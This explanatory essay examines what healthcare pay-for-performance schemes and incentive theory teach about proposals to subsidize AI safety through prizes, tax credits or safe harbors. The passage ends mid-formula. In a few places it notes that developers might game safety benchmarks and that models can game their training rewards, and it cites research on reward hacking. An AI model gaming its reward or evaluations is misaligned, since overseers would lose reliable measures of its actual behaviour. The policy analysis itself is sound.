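# What pay-for-performance in healthcare teaches about subsidizing AI safety

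## How pay-for-performance works, and what is proposed for AI safety

Under pay-for-performance, part of a hospital's or doctor's income depends on how they score on set measures of quality. They earn more for good scores or less for bad ones. Large public schemes began in the United States in 2003 and the United Kingdom in 2004, and researchers soon began studying them. *Systematic review* (Van Herck, De Smedt and colleagues, 2010) covers 128 evaluations of pay-for-performance from 1990 to 2009.

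Some scholars and policy advocates now want governments to reward AI developers for safety in similar ways, through prizes, tax credits or protection from lawsuits. AI safety means work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. Hospitals and AI companies differ in important ways, but the hospital schemes are a long-running test of the general idea.

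### Why health systems began to pay for quality

Older payment methods in medicine reward something other than good care. Under fee-for-service, an insurer pays a separate fee for every visit, test and procedure, so a doctor who does more earns more, whether or not the patient benefits. *Provider Payment Systems and Incentives* (Acquatella, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that general practitioners in Copenhagen provided markedly more of certain services after they began to receive fees for them in 1987. It also gives the example of Epogen, an anemia drug. Medicare, the US public insurance program for older and some disabled people, used to pay providers more for each dose than it cost them, and dialysis patients received more of the drug than they needed. Use fell after Medicare included the drug in a fixed payment.

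Fixed payments have the opposite problem. A hospital with a set budget, or a set price per patient, keeps whatever it doesn't spend, so it has a reason to provide too little care and to prefer patients who will be cheap to treat.

Neither method pays more for better care. Acquatella and colleagues describe pay-for-performance as a response to this problem, where a doctor who gives inadequate care earns as much as one who gives excellent care. In practice, it has usually been added to the older methods rather than replacing them. Medicare still pays hospitals mainly by the admission, and its quality programs raise or lower that payment by a few percent.

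### Six programs

Six programs recur in the research. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, set up four of them, and the other two belong to Britain's National Health Service (NHS).

- The Premier Hospital Quality Incentive Demonstration began in October 2003. According to CMS's *Evaluation of the Premier Hospital Quality Incentive Demonstration* (2009), 278 hospitals volunteered, and those with the best scores in five areas of care, such as heart attack and pneumonia, won bonuses.
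- Hospital Value-Based Purchasing took the idea nationwide. Under the rules in CMS's *The Hospital Value-Based Purchasing (VBP) Program*, the agency withholds 2% of each hospital's base Medicare payments and pays the money back according to scores.
- The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program has since October 2012 cut payments to hospitals whose patients return too often within 30 days. It covers six conditions and procedures, and CMS's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* puts the maximum cut at 3%. Sepsis will join the list for payments from fiscal year 2030, under CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026).
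- The Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program takes 1% from the quarter of hospitals with the worst record on infections and complications, as CMS's *Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program* sets out.
- Advancing Quality brought the Premier design to all 24 acute hospital trusts in north-west England in October 2008. McDonald, Boaden and colleagues (2015), in *A qualitative and quantitative evaluation of the Advancing Quality pay-for-performance programme*, give its history.
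- The Quality and Outcomes Framework, which dates from 2004, pays family-doctor practices for points that they earn on indicators such as blood pressure control and childhood vaccination. Participation is voluntary, though BMA's *Quality and outcomes framework (QOF)*, a page from the doctors' union, records that NHS England imposed the 2026/27 changes after the union's GP committee had rejected that year's contract offer.

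### What a scheme measures

The usual classes of quality measure are structure, process and outcome, which come from the physician Avedis Donabedian and appear in *Understanding Quality Measurement*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). A structure measure, or more plainly an input measure, records what a hospital spends or installs, such as how many nurses it employs. A process measure records what staff do, such as giving aspirin to a heart attack patient within 24 hours of arrival. An outcome measure records what happens to people as a result, such as whether the heart attack patient leaves the hospital alive.

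A process score is the percentage of eligible patients who receive a specified treatment, so it depends heavily on which patients are excluded as ineligible. Suppose 200 heart attack patients arrive in a year and 20 of them cannot safely take aspirin. The score excludes those 20. If 171 of the remaining 180 receive aspirin in time, the score is 95%.

Outcomes need another step, because a hospital with sicker patients will have more deaths however good its staff are. CMS dealt with this in the Premier demonstration by dividing the observed survival rate by the rate one would expect for patients with those risk factors:

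survival index = observed survival rate ÷ expected survival rate

If 92% of patients survive when 90% were expected to, the index is about 1.02. This correction, called risk adjustment, is only as accurate as the data on how sick the patients were, which come largely from the hospital.

Input measures are easy to verify but are the least directly connected to patients' health. Process measures are within a hospital's control, but they matter only to the extent that the recommended step helps patients. Outcomes are what patients care about, but they depend partly on luck and are slower to respond. Across the studies that Van Herck and colleagues reviewed, process scores generally improved more than outcomes did. Of Premier's 34 measures, 27 were process measures and seven were outcome measures. It had no outcome measures for heart failure or pneumonia, so a hospital's pneumonia bonus did not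 depend on how many of its pneumonia patients died.

### From score to payment

A payer can reward hospitals for their rank or for reaching a fixed mark. Premier awarded bonuses by rank. In each clinical area, the top tenth of hospitals received a bonus of 2% of their Medicare payments for those patients, the next tenth received 1%, and the rest received nothing. In the third year, CMS added penalties for hospitals that still fell below marks set by the bottom fifth in year one. When bonuses depend on rank, a hospital can't know in advance what score will earn one, because that depends on how the others score. Ranking also guarantees that some hospitals lose, however much they all improve. In the Hospital-Acquired Condition program, about a quarter of hospitals forfeit 1% every year.

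The Quality and Outcomes Framework uses fixed marks with a sliding scale between them. NHS England's *Quality and Outcomes Framework guidance for 2026/27* (2026) gives the formula:

points earned = (achievement − lower threshold) ÷ (upper threshold − lower threshold) × points available

One childhood vaccination indicator is worth up to 18 points, with thresholds of 86% and 96%. A practice that vaccinates 89% of eligible children is three-tenths of the way between the thresholds, so it earns three-tenths of the points, or 5.4. Pulse's *Global sum increases by 5.4% for GP practices in 2026/27* (2026) puts the value of a point at £227.95, so the practice earns about £1,230 before an adjustment for the size of its patient list.

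Under this formula alone, a practice that raises its vaccination rate from 50% to 60% earns nothing, although it has improved more than one that goes from 88% to 89%. For 2026/27, NHS England added a second way to earn payment on the childhood vaccination indicators, by improving more than five percentage points over the practice's own baseline. The practice that reached 60% now earns five points. Similarly, in Hospital Value-Based Purchasing, CMS scores each hospital on both achievement and improvement and counts the higher score.

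Advancing Quality had three sets of rules in its first two years. It began as a tournament, with 4% bonuses for the top quarter of hospitals and 2% for the next quarter. For the following six months, a hospital first had to beat the previous year's median, and could then earn more for improvement or for rank. From April 2010, the programme withheld income instead of paying bonuses, and a hospital recovered the money only by meeting its targets. McDonald and colleagues report that the yearly sum at stake stayed the same throughout, but it is still hard to tell which rule produced any change found in north-west England after 2010.

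The size of the incentives varies widely. Van Herck and colleagues put most American incentives at 1 to 2% of a provider's income, which they called remarkably low. Premier paid $8.85 million to 123 hospitals in its first year, an average of about $72,000 each, and CMS's *Premier Hospital Quality Incentive Demonstration* (2007) lists the smallest award as $900. In the early years of the British framework, bonuses could add up to 25% to a practice's income. In Harvard Magazine's *Are Hospital Pay-for-Performance Programs Failing?*, the health policy researcher Ashish Jha compared Hospital Value-Based Purchasing to a boss who puts 2% of your salary at risk and gives you 38 tasks: "So you just ignore it." That is plausible, but Van Herck and colleagues found no clear relation between the size of an incentive and its effect.

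### Who measures and who receives the money

In all six programs, much of the data comes from the party whose income depends on it. Staff at Advancing Quality hospitals had 30 days to record whether each patient had received the recommended care. In the Quality and Outcomes Framework, software extracts the data from records that the practice writes. NHS England allows local health authorities to inspect a sample but does not require practices to submit supporting evidence routinely. CMS computes complication rates from the claims hospitals file to get paid. Patient surveys, which count toward Hospital Value-Based Purchasing, are an exception.

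Who receives the bonus also matters. Medicare pays the hospital, but the doctor or nurse who decides whether to order aspirin may never receive any of the money. Van Herck and colleagues therefore recommended paying individuals or teams. Acquatella and colleagues point out that people in a small group feel the incentive more strongly, but the group may have too few patients to tell real improvement from chance.

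Premier's bonuses were new money, whereas Hospital Value-Based Purchasing only redistributes existing money, so one hospital's gain is another's loss.

### The case for subsidizing AI safety

The argument for paying AI developers starts from a similar complaint about what the market rewards. *Racing to Safety*, by the law professors Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, estimates that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times as much on capability as on safety. A company keeps the revenue from a more capable model, but if the model contributes to a disaster, much of the loss falls on people who never dealt with the company. Economists call such a cost an externality and expect companies to spend too little on preventing it.

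The spending ratio does not prove the point by itself, since nobody knows what the right ratio is. Companies also have selfish reasons to pay for some safety work, because customers dislike unreliable products. The argument is strongest for what Eyal-Cohen and Arbel call tail risks: systemic failures, malicious use and loss of human control. These are so improbable or distant that customers will not pay much to avoid them, and the damage could be more than any company could cover.

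Regulation could force developers to bear more of the cost. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel think this option is largely unavailable in the United States, where policymakers see AI as a race with China and believe such rules would handicap only American firms. A subsidy avoids that objection because it makes safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable. But it also leaves developers with as much reason to race as they had before.

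Medicare is also in a stronger position than a government that subsidizes AI safety would be, because it buys the care and can hold back part of the price. An AI safety subsidy would pay for a benefit to third parties, most of whom would never know whether they received it.

### What the AI proposals would reward

A prize is a sum that a funder promises in advance to whoever achieves a stated result, regardless of what the winner spent. A tax credit reduces the tax that a company owes, usually by a fraction of what it spends on an approved activity. With a 20% credit, $10 million of qualifying research would cut the tax bill by $2 million. A safe harbor is a rule that protects a company from some legal liability if it meets stated conditions. A rebuttable presumption gives weaker protection, since a court assumes that the company took reasonable care only until the other side disproves it.

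These names describe how a developer receives the reward. What the developer must do to earn it matters more for a comparison with hospitals, and the same instrument can reward quite different things. A legislature could grant a safe harbor for publishing a safety plan, or for passing an inspection by an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that government designates or licenses to assess AI systems or their developers. A funder could award a prize for a high score on a safety benchmark, a fixed set of tests that scores an AI model on safe behavior.

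| What earns the reward | Form it could take for AI | Nearest hospital counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Tax credit for safety research, as in Eyal-Cohen and Arbel | An input measure, such as nurse numbers |
| Published documents | Safe harbor for a developer that publishes a safety plan | Medicare's smaller yearly rate increase for hospitals that fail to report quality data |
| An audit or certificate | Safe harbor or rebuttable presumption for a developer that an IVO has approved | Medicare's requirement that hospitals use certified electronic records to earn the full rate increase |
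| A test score | Prize for results on a safety benchmark | Premier bonuses and Hospital Value-Based Purchasing |

Only the bottom row ties payment directly to a score, so the hospital evidence applies to it most closely. The other rows may still do so indirectly, because an auditor needs evidence before issuing a certificate, and test results are an obvious choice. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel also propose rewarding consumers who choose secure AI products and recapturing tax benefits from unsafe developers. Someone would have to decide which products are secure and which developers are unsafe.

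None of the four rows describes a reward for outcomes of the kind hospitals are measured on. CMS can count heart attack patients who died, but nobody can calculate a yearly rate of catastrophes averted. A benchmark records how a model behaves in a constructed situation, rather than the results of its real-world use.

### What the hospital evidence has to answer

The first question about any scheme is whether the payments raise the score more than it would have risen anyway. In the Premier hospitals, the average pneumonia score rose from 69.3% to 85.8% in two years, but without a comparison to hospitals outside the program, this is little evidence that the payments caused the rise. If they did, the next question is whether fewer patients die or suffer complications, or whether staff merely complete more of the listed steps.

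Some of the rise may come from gaming, or raising the score without improving care. One form is upcoding, in which a hospital records its patients as sicker than before so that the same results look better or earn more. Researchers need to know who does this and how much of the rise it explains.

Selection can also change a score, even when no one enters false data. A surgeon may decline a risky patient. Hospitals that expect to win may be the ones that sign up, and Premier's 278 volunteers came from about 444 hospitals that received the offer.

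Pay-for-performance may also draw effort away from work that no measure covers, or better habits may spread to that work. Payers also change what they reward. In July 2009, less than a year after the program started, Advancing Quality began to phase out its measure for giving heart attack patients beta-blockers on arrival. Such changes raise the question of whether doctors keep up a practice after the payment for it ends. An AI scheme would face the same question, because prize funds run out and tax credits expire.

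## Theory: paying for work that can be only partly measured

Economists had a theory of how to pay for partly measurable work more than a decade before Medicare paid its first bonuses for quality. In principal-agent models, one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) for work that the principal can't fully observe. In early models, the agent had a single task, so a bonus could change only how hard the agent worked. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the agent several tasks, some easier to measure than others, so a bonus also changes how the agent divides attention among them.

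Holmström and Milgrom's main illustration was a dispute over paying schoolteachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and anything else the tests left out. Holmström and Milgrom showed that the opponents could be right, and that a fixed salary could be best, even if the tests were accurate and teachers responded strongly to money.

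Medical work can also be only partly measured. *Multitasking, Quality and Pay for Performance* (Kaarbøe and Siciliani, 2008) gives the example of diabetes care, where a payer can verify that a doctor ordered a blood test but not how well the doctor explained the illness to the patient.

### A worked example

Suppose a doctor divides effort between blood tests (a), which the payer measures, and explanations (b), which it doesn't. The cost of this effort to the doctor is

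cost = (a² + b²)/2 + c·ab

The number c describes how the tasks interact. If c is positive, more effort on one task makes the other harder, as when both have to fit into a ten-minute appointment. If c is negative, more effort on one makes the other easier, perhaps because a test result gives the doctor something definite to explain.

The doctor cares about patients enough to value each unit of either task at 1, and also receives a bonus of p for each unit of a. So the doctor chooses a and b to maximize

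(1 + p)·a + b − cost

At the best choice, a little more effort on either task is worth exactly what it costs:

1 + p = a + c·b

1 = b + c·a

Solving these two equations gives the doctor's effort with and without a bonus. The last column assumes that a unit of b is worth three times as much to patients as a unit of a.

| How the tasks interact | Bonus p | Measured effort a | Unmeasured effort b | Value to patients, a + 3b |
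|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compete (c = 0.5) | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| Compete (c = 0.5) | 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.33 |
| Help each other (c = −0.5) | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 8.00 |
| Help each other (c = −0.5) | 0.5 | 2.67 | 2.33 | 9.67 |

When the tasks compete, the bonus doubles the effort that the payer can see and halves the effort that it can't, and patients end up worse off. When they help each other, the same bonus raises both. (The lower rows start from higher numbers because each task makes the other cheaper.)

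A bonus can help patients even when tasks compete. Each extra unit of a displaces c units of b, so patients gain 1 and lose 3c, and they are worse off only if c is above one-third. At c = 0.2 the tasks still compete, but a bonus of 0.5 raises the value to patients from 3.33 to 3.54.

Kaarbøe and Siciliani derive the general rule for a provider who cares somewhat about patients. The best price for measured work is its benefit to patients, plus the benefit gained or minus the benefit lost as unmeasured work changes along with it. In the example, this price is 1 − 3c. If the tasks help each other, the payer should offer more than the measured work alone is worth, because the bonus also increases unmeasured work. If they compete, the best price may be low or zero.

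The best bonus may also be high, which Kaarbøe and Siciliani call somewhat surprising. In the example with c = 0.5, the unmeasured work b falls to zero when the bonus reaches 1, so a larger bonus can't displace any more of it. If the measured work is valuable enough, losing all the unmeasured work can be worth it.

The example also depends heavily on the doctor's own motivation. Without it, the doctor would do nothing for a flat salary, so a bonus for a could not reduce b. Acquatella and colleagues note that health systems with salaries or fixed hospital budgets often rely on providers' altruism for good care. A bonus is therefore most dangerous where people already do a lot of valuable work that isn't measured. A bonus for passing safety tests could not reduce an AI developer's other safety work if the developer was doing none.

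### Why a good measure can be a bad basis for payment

A measure that tracks quality before a bonus can overstate it afterwards. In this example, a is a perfect guide to b before the bonus. A doctor with twice the motivation does twice as much of both, so a researcher who compared doctors would find that those who order more blood tests also explain more. With a bonus of 0.5 and c = 0.5, a is 1.33 and b is 0.33, whereas a doctor with the same a before the bonus would have had a b of 1.33.

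The economist George Baker argued in 1992 that a measure is useful for incentives only to the extent that the actions that raise it also raise what the payer values. This is separate from how closely the measure tracked that value before the incentive was introduced. In Baker's model, the agent knows things about each situation that the payer doesn't. Suppose a hospital earns a bonus for every pneumonia patient who gets an antibiotic quickly. Staff can see that one patient needs it urgently and another probably has something else, but the bonus is the same for both, so it gives them no reason to treat the urgent patient first.

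This affects how to read evidence for a measure. If high-scoring hospitals have fewer deaths, that doesn't show that a hospital will reduce its deaths by raising its score. Likewise, if a safety benchmark separates safer AI models from less safe ones while developers have little reason to train for it, training a model to score higher may not make it safer.

Now suppose the doctor can raise the score by gaming as well as by doing the measured work, and that adding g to the score by gaming costs g². The doctor games until a little more would cost as much as it earns, so g = p/2. At p = 0.5 and c = 0.5, real effort on a rises by 0.67 and gaming adds 0.25, so gaming makes up about 27% of the rise in the score. If gaming cost a tenth as much, it would make up 79%.

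As a crude example of gaming, Holmström and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 passing students the answers to a state test to get a better performance rating. In AI there may be two parties to worry about, since a developer can game a benchmark and a model can game the reward it receives in training. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the results of Holmström and Milgrom and of Baker to gaming by models.

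### Goodhart's law

These failures are often grouped under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once authorities used them for control. The familiar wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, came later from Strathern, as *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts. That wording is too sweeping to help much in designing a payment scheme, because some measures work reasonably well as targets. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can fail.

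The simplest failure is regressional. A score is partly luck, so a payer who picks the highest scorers also picks the luckiest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to drafting basketball players on height alone. If half the variation in hospital scores is luck, a hospital that scores 10 points above average is probably only about 5 points better than average. Every inexact measure has this problem, but it is the mildest failure, because the payer gives some bonuses to the wrong hospitals and nobody's care gets worse.

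In the extremal variant, the score tracks the goal within the ordinary range but not outside it. Raising the share of pneumonia patients who get prompt antibiotics from 60% to 80% may well help, but reaching 100% might require staff to treat patients before diagnosing them.

The causal variant occurs when someone acts on a measure that doesn't itself produce the goal. Well-managed hospitals may keep complete records and have low death rates. If a payer rewards complete records, hospitals will keep them, but the death rate may not change.

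In the adversarial variant, the agent's aims differ from the payer's. Manheim and Garrabrant tell the story, possibly a legend, of British officials in colonial India who offered a reward for dead cobras, so people began to breed cobras. Gaming and the doctor's shift from explanations to blood tests are both examples of this variant.

The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A payer can reduce the effect of luck on scores by using more data or by discounting extreme scores. An upper threshold, like the 96% at which the Quality and Outcomes Framework stops paying more for one childhood vaccination, removes the reason to push a score to its extreme. These remedies do little to stop a provider from falsifying records, so the payer also needs audits.

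*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between the measure and the goal occur. If such gaps are not too rare, strongly optimizing the measure can do damage, but in practice nobody is likely to have good data on the rarest and largest gaps.

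### How strong the incentive should be

Even a score that nobody has manipulated changes for reasons the provider doesn't control. A surgeon who performs 100 operations a year, each with a 2% risk of death, will by chance have no deaths in about one year in seven and four or more in another one year in seven. A large bonus for low mortality would make the surgeon's income depend partly on chance. Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* also uses a surgeon to explain that someone who dislikes risk will want extra pay for bearing it, so the payer has to weigh the benefit of a stronger incentive against that cost.

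Holmström and Milgrom put a figure on it. If the noise in the score has variance σ² and r is the provider's aversion to risk, the cost of the risk is r·p²σ²/2, so doubling the bonus quadruples the cost. Adding this to the worked example gives the best bonus:

p = (1 − 3c) ÷ (1 + rσ²(1 − c²))

The formula treats the doctor's effort as a cost and the doctor's satisfaction in the work as a benefit, as Holmström and Milgrom do. If the tasks are independent (c = 0) and the score is exact, the best bonus is 1, the full value of a. It falls to 0.5 when rσ² is 1 and to 0.2 when rσ² is 4. Noise lowers the best bonus here but never eliminates it. Competition between tasks can eliminate it, because the numerator reaches zero at c = 1/3 whatever the noise. At c = 0.5 the numerator is negative, so the payer would ideally charge the doctor for each blood test. If that isn't possible, the best bonus is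 zero.

Holmström and Milgrom point out in a footnote that gaming has much the same effect as noise. Effort spent on gaming is wasted, and a stronger incentive increases the waste. With c = 0 and an exact score, the best bonus falls from 1 to 0.67 if gaming is possible at a cost of g².

A payer can use stronger incentives if it can remove some of the luck from the score. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) states that another piece of information is worth using if and only if it adds to what the payer can infer about the agent's actions. Risk adjustment fits this principle well, because the payer can infer more about care from patients' survival if it knows how sick they were. Comparing hospitals also fits, if a bad flu season affects them all. But Holmström warns that comparison can damage cooperation among agents who work together. Under a scheme like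 Premier's, which paid by rank, a hospital that taught its methods to a neighbor could lose its own bonus.

Risk aversion may not matter much for a large company, which can absorb a bad year more easily than a surgeon can. Holmström and Milgrom consider this objection and reply that even a risk-neutral agent should have weaker incentives when the measure captures the principal's real benefit poorly. Baker's problem is therefore probably more important than noise for big hospitals and AI developers.

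*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) applies the multitask model to AI benchmarks. A designer chooses how much each test item counts toward the total score, and a lab decides what to spend on improving its AI model. An item should count for more if society values improvement on it, if improvement is cheap and if results vary little by chance. Chance includes the random seed of a training run, which can change a score even when the developer changes nothing else. The lab receives no payment for a high score but wants one for its own sake, so benchmarks can redirect effort even without a prize.

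### When a flat payment is best

Holmström and Milgrom's strongest result applies when the unmeasured task is essential. For example, a homeowner hires a contractor to remodel a kitchen. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, and the job is worthless without those. The contractor will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and can move time freely between finishing on time and the unmeasured tasks. Any bonus for punctuality then draws all the contractor's attention to punctuality, so the best contract pays a fixed sum, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

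These assumptions are extreme, but the result fits a pattern that had puzzled economists. Commercial construction contracts often reward finishing on time, but home remodeling contracts rarely do, even though remodeling delays are common and very disruptive. Holmström and Milgrom argue that commercial buyers can specify and check quality more easily, so the contractor can't save time by doing worse work.

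The right incentive for one task depends on how well the payer can measure the others. Better monitoring of one task can justify a larger bonus for another. A payer may also be able to divide the work, giving the measurable tasks to one person with a strong incentive and the rest to another on a salary. It is easier to separate blood tests from office paperwork than to separate two parts of the same consultation.

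Another option is to reduce the reward for whatever competes with the neglected task. In a talk reported by MIT Sloan, Holmström gave the Gulf oil spill as a case where safety was the neglected task and strong incentives for output may have led to compromises on it. A company in that situation could pay for safety, if it could measure it, or pay less for output. A subsidy for AI safety pays for safety but leaves the reward for competing work unchanged.

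### Motivation crowd-out

The worked example assumes that the doctor's own motivation stays at 1 whatever the payer does. Psychologists have long argued that payment can weaken it. In a 1970s experiment, college students worked on an interesting puzzle, some for pay and some not. When both groups later had free time, the unpaid students played with the puzzle significantly more.

Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, explain this without assuming that people simply dislike incentives. The person offering a reward often knows more about the task than the recipient does. The recipient may reasonably infer from the offer that the task is unpleasant, or that they aren't trusted to do it unpaid. The reward still has its ordinary effect, but this inference offsets some of it and persists after the reward stops. Bénabou and Tirole therefore expect such rewards to have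 a weak effect while they last and to do harm once withdrawn.

The argument holds only if the payer knows something that the agent doesn't and is more inclined to offer rewards when the task is unattractive or the agent is less able. If the payer is more inclined to offer them when the task is attractive or the agent is more able, a reward strengthens motivation instead. An experienced surgeon probably learns little about surgery from a Medicare bonus, so the argument may apply better to newcomers or to unfamiliar work.

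In their later paper *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, Bénabou and Tirole model people as doing good partly because they care about the cause and partly because they want others, or themselves, to see them as people who care. A reward makes it harder to tell why someone acted. A paid blood donor may have come for the money, so the donation is weaker evidence of the donor's character. If donors care enough about reputation, paying them can reduce total donations. Similarly, when a company publishes unflattering safety results at its own expense, the public learns something about its priorities. The public would learn less if the company received a tax credit for publishing.

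Crowd-out, like competition between tasks, can raise measured effort and lower unmeasured effort. Suppose the tasks are independent (c = 0), so that without a bonus the doctor puts 1 unit of effort into each. If a bonus of 0.5 for the measured task lowers the doctor's own motivation for both tasks from 1 to 0.6, measured effort rises to 1.1 and unmeasured effort falls to 0.6. When the bonus ends, effort would return to its original levels if the tasks had merely competed. If motivation had fallen and did not recover, measured effort would instead drop to 0.6.

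*Economic incentives and social preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2011) surveyed 50 experiments and found that incentives commonly interact with social motives such as altruism, weakening them in some cases and strengthening them in others. None of this shows that crowd-out is the usual result.

### What theory leaves to data

The sign and size of c depend on the kind of work, and people who do the work can misjudge them. Kaarbøe and Siciliani cite a survey of English family doctors taken before the Quality and Outcomes Framework began. Nearly a third thought that better care for chronic conditions would make acute care worse. After the framework was in place, fewer doctors believed that this had happened. How easily measures can be gamed is at least as uncertain, because the people who know most about it have little reason to reveal it.

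A payer can't settle either matter from the score alone. In the worked example, the bonus raises measured effort by 0.67 whether c is 0.5 or −0.5, and gaming adds 0.25 in both cases, so a scheme that harms patients produces the same score as one that helps them. To tell the two apart, someone has to collect information on b from a source unconnected to the bonus.

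## Randomized trials of paying for quality

In a randomized trial, chance decides which clinics can earn a bonus. Without randomization, clinics that volunteer may already be improving faster than the rest, and a country that adopts pay-for-performance may change other health policies at the same time. Researchers who compare national programs have to guess at such differences and correct for them. In a randomized trial, the groups differ at the start only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

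Few of these trials involve hospitals. The US government introduced pay-for-performance for Medicare hospitals nationwide, which left no similar group of hospitals without it (Petersen, Simpson and colleagues, 2013, *Effects of Individual Physician-Level and Practice-Level Financial Incentives on Hypertension Care*). A hospital trial would also need many hospitals, because it would have to assign whole hospitals. Kairies-Schwarz and Souček (2020), in *Performance Pay in Hospitals*, instead gave German hospital doctors invented cases online. Bonuses and penalties led the doctors to choose the best treatment significantly more often only where the ordinary payment strongly favored a different treatment. Choices about invented patients are weak evidence of what a hospital would do.

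### Whether bonuses improve measured care

*Effect of Pay-for-Performance Incentives on Quality of Care in Small Practices* (Bardach et al., 2013) studied 84 primary care clinics in New York City for a year. All had the same electronic record software, help from quality improvement specialists and quarterly reports on their performance. Half the clinics could also earn up to $200 per patient and $100,000 per clinic for meeting targets on heart disease prevention. Payments were higher for patients who had other illnesses, were uninsured or were on Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes, so clinics had less reason to avoid them.

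The share of eligible patients on aspirin or a similar drug rose by 12.0 percentage points in the bonus clinics and by 6.1 in the control clinics. Without a control group, the bonus would have looked about twice as effective as it was. The share of patients with diabetes whose blood pressure was under control rose by 9.0 points with the bonus and by 1.2 without it.

Petersen and colleagues found an effect of similar size in 12 outpatient clinics of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to US military veterans. Every four months, reviewers checked 40 randomly chosen records for each doctor. A doctor earned $9.10 for each patient whose blood pressure was controlled or who had received an appropriate response to high blood pressure, and another $9.10 if the patient was on recommended drugs. Doctors paid individually earned an average of $2,672 over the trial, about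 1.6% of a year's salary. Their score on the first measure improved by 8.4 points more than the control group's, though the plausible range is about 2 to 13. On the drug measure, the two groups did not differ significantly.

That 8.4-point figure may overstate the bonus's effect. With only three clinics in each group, chance can easily leave the groups unequal at the start. The individually paid doctors rose from 75% to 84%, while the control doctors started and ended at 86%. Some of the gain could have come from the paid doctors having more room to improve.

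A bonus also gives a clinic more money, which might improve care even with no conditions attached. Basinga, Gertler and colleagues (2011), in *Effect on maternal and child health services in Rwanda*, separated the effect of the conditions from the effect of the extra money. Eighty Rwandan clinics began to earn a fee for each of 14 services, such as $4.59 for a birth at the clinic, and the government multiplied the total by a quality score between 0 and 1. Another 86 clinics waited 23 months for the scheme, and until then received a budget increase equal to the average amount the bonus clinics were earning from it.

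Births at clinics rose by 23% relative to the control group. Preventive visits rose by 56% for children under two and by 132% for older children up to age five. Neither full immunization nor the number of women who completed four prenatal visits improved. *Using Performance Incentives to Improve Health Outcomes* (Gertler and Vermeersch, 2012) also found gains in babies' weight and in the height of children aged two to four.

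Basinga and colleagues conclude that the scheme worked best where the fees were highest and the work was easiest. For the children's services, ease probably mattered more than the fee. The scheme paid only $0.18 for a growth check and $0.92 for a complete vaccination course, but the course requires vaccines at five different ages.

The Rwandan study was not strictly randomized. Researchers assigned districts by coin toss, but the government then redrew the district boundaries, and some of the new districts contained clinics that already earned bonuses under older projects. So the researchers had to switch the assignment of eight of the 19 districts in the final comparison. A working paper on the study, *Impact of paying primary health centers for performance in Rwanda*, calls it quasi-experimental.

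### Whom to pay

The VA trial tested three kinds of bonus. The first went to individual doctors, the second was split equally among a practice's doctors, nurses and other staff, and the third combined the two. The estimated gains over the control group were 8.4, 3.2 and 5.1 points, respectively, and only the first was statistically significant. Doctors in the combined group earned the most, $4,270 on average, so the largest payments did not produce the largest estimated gain.

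These estimates are too imprecise to show that paying individuals works better than paying teams. Some of the teams were also barely teams, since participants at two of the sites with team bonuses told Petersen and colleagues that they didn't know who else was in their practice.

In *Effect of Financial Incentives to Physicians, Patients, or Both on Lipid Levels*, Asch, Troxel and colleagues (2015) compared paying doctors, patients or both to lower patients' LDL cholesterol, which raises the risk of heart disease. Doctors earned money when their patients met cholesterol targets. Patients could win a daily lottery if an electronic pill bottle recorded that they had taken their statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. The maximum payment for a year was $1,024 in the doctors' group and $1,022 in the patients' group, according to *Cost-effectiveness of Financial Incentives for Patients and Physicians*.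 In the group where both were paid, each payment was half as large.

The review *Learnings from Implementation Strategies to Improve Lipid Management* reports that only payments split between doctor and patient lowered cholesterol more than no payment did, and that the extra reduction was modest. A doctor can prescribe a higher dose but can't make the patient take it, so it makes sense that splitting the money worked better than giving it all to one of them. Patients in the control group also had electronic pill bottles and quarterly cholesterol tests, so the trial measured the effect of adding payments to unusually close monitoring.

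### Paying for inputs or for outcomes

Paying for a step in care can improve the step without improving health. In *Effect of Patient Financial Incentives on Statin Adherence and Lipid Control*, a later trial, payments led patients to open their pill bottles more regularly, but their cholesterol fell no more than the control group's. Paying for the outcome can also fail. *Effect of Financial Incentives for Process, Outcomes, or Both* reports a trial in which 764 patients could earn money for taking statins, for lowering their cholesterol, or for both. None of the three payment schemes did better than no payment.

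In *Different Strokes for Different Folks*, Mohanan, Donato and colleagues (2019) made the same comparison with 135 private maternity providers in rural Karnataka, a state in southern India. They paid 38 providers for following care guidelines and 53 for their patients' health, and the other 44 were a control group. All three groups received the same guidelines. They call the contract that paid for following guidelines an input contract, although most of what it rewarded would usually count as process.

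The input contract covered five areas, from care in pregnancy to advice on looking after a newborn. In childbirth care, a provider earned 750 rupees for each percentage point above 65% of the recommended steps. The outcome contract covered heavy bleeding after birth (postpartum hemorrhage), sepsis, newborn deaths and pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. For hemorrhage, the formula was

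payment = 850 rupees × (35 − percentage of patients with hemorrhage)

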